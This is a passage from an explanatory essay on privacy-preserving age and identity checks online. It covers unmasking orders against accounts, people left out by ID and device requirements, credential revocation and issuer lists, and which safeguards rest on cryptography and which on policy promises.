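An order against one account is much better for privacy than a rule that everyone must register, but a platform can only hand over what it has. If an account is backed by an anonymous token, the tribunal might get only an internet address. The government would then be tempted to make platforms collect every user's name in advance, even though the power is aimed at a few suspects.

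A tribunal could avoid some mistakes by hearing from the account holder, through the platform, before it reveals her name. Otherwise, someone could accuse a critic of vilification mainly to find out who she is. Even a justified order may identify the wrong person. If an agent posted the abuse through a rented account, the order would name whoever rented the account out, and she may never have seen the post.

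### People the checks leave out

A site can shut people out without tracing them. Besides the 850 million people who have no official identification, many lack the right device. *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS* (2026) criticises the EU's age app for requiring Android or iOS. Someone with a valid passport but only an old computer and a basic phone could be unable to get a proof of age. Iris scans can also exclude people whose eye conditions make scanning unreliable and people who live far from an Orb.

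Some services withdraw from places that require age checks. Minocha and colleagues report that the social network Bluesky left Mississippi because of the state's age-check law for social media. Adults there lost access too, even if they had an identity document.

Having several issuers can reduce the number of people shut out, but only if the issuers accept different evidence. Suppose ten million adults need a credential and one issuer wrongly refuses one in 1,000 of them, or 10,000 people. If a second issuer made mistakes at the same rate but independently of the first, both would refuse only about ten people. But if the 10,000 were refused because they had no passport, and the second issuer also required one, all of them would remain shut out.

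People can also lose a credential they already have. An issuer sometimes needs to revoke one, for example after a theft, but it could use the same power to silence a dissident. If it issued tokens monthly, it could refuse her next batch without knowing where she posts, and within a month she would lose access to every site that required its tokens.

Minocha and colleagues warn that the standard for mobile driving licences, which websites could use for private age checks, doesn't describe how to handle revocation. A badly designed system could let a government cut off someone's internet access by invalidating their ID. A company that runs an issuer could do the same to its own users, perhaps because an automated system had mistaken them for fraudsters.

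Whoever chooses the issuers has a broader version of this power, and the rules for choosing them reflect different views of whom users should trust. The Commission will keep the EU's list of trusted proof-of-age providers. World decides how people enrol in World ID, while each Moderator in PACT chooses its own Anchors. Florida requires adult sites to offer an anonymous check by a non-governmental company that is American-owned and American-controlled.

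Removing a dishonest issuer from such a list also cuts off its honest users. The body that keeps the list should therefore publish its reasons, give people time to move to another issuer, and let the issuer challenge the decision in court.

### Guarantees and promises

Supporters usually answer these concerns by listing safeguards. A few of these hold because of mathematics, but others depend on a company or government keeping its word.

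If the software works correctly, blind signatures are a technical guarantee against tracing, even if a new government orders the issuer to trace people. Splitting iris codes between organisations is also a technical protection, but it fails if enough of them combine their shares.

Choice of issuer and optional use both depend on policy. The software can support fifty issuers, but a site may accept only one, and a government may license only one. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU wallet is voluntary for citizens, but a person who needs it to reach most of her friends has little choice. To keep it optional, the law would have to require sites to offer another way in that isn't much slower or more intrusive.

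Users usually can't check a company's promise not to store their data. Auditors can inspect the company's servers, but they can't rule out a copy elsewhere. Verification that runs entirely on the user's phone is safer because the company never receives the face or document. Independent researchers can examine the software and watch what it sends, much as Minocha and colleagues did with Yoti's.

Someone with the power to reverse a rejection has to read the user's appeal and answer it before she loses her customers or friends. Discord's breach is a reason to design appeals that don't collect documents. A site could let a rejected user try a different issuer, or show her ID in person at a post office or library, where a clerk could look at it and hand it back.
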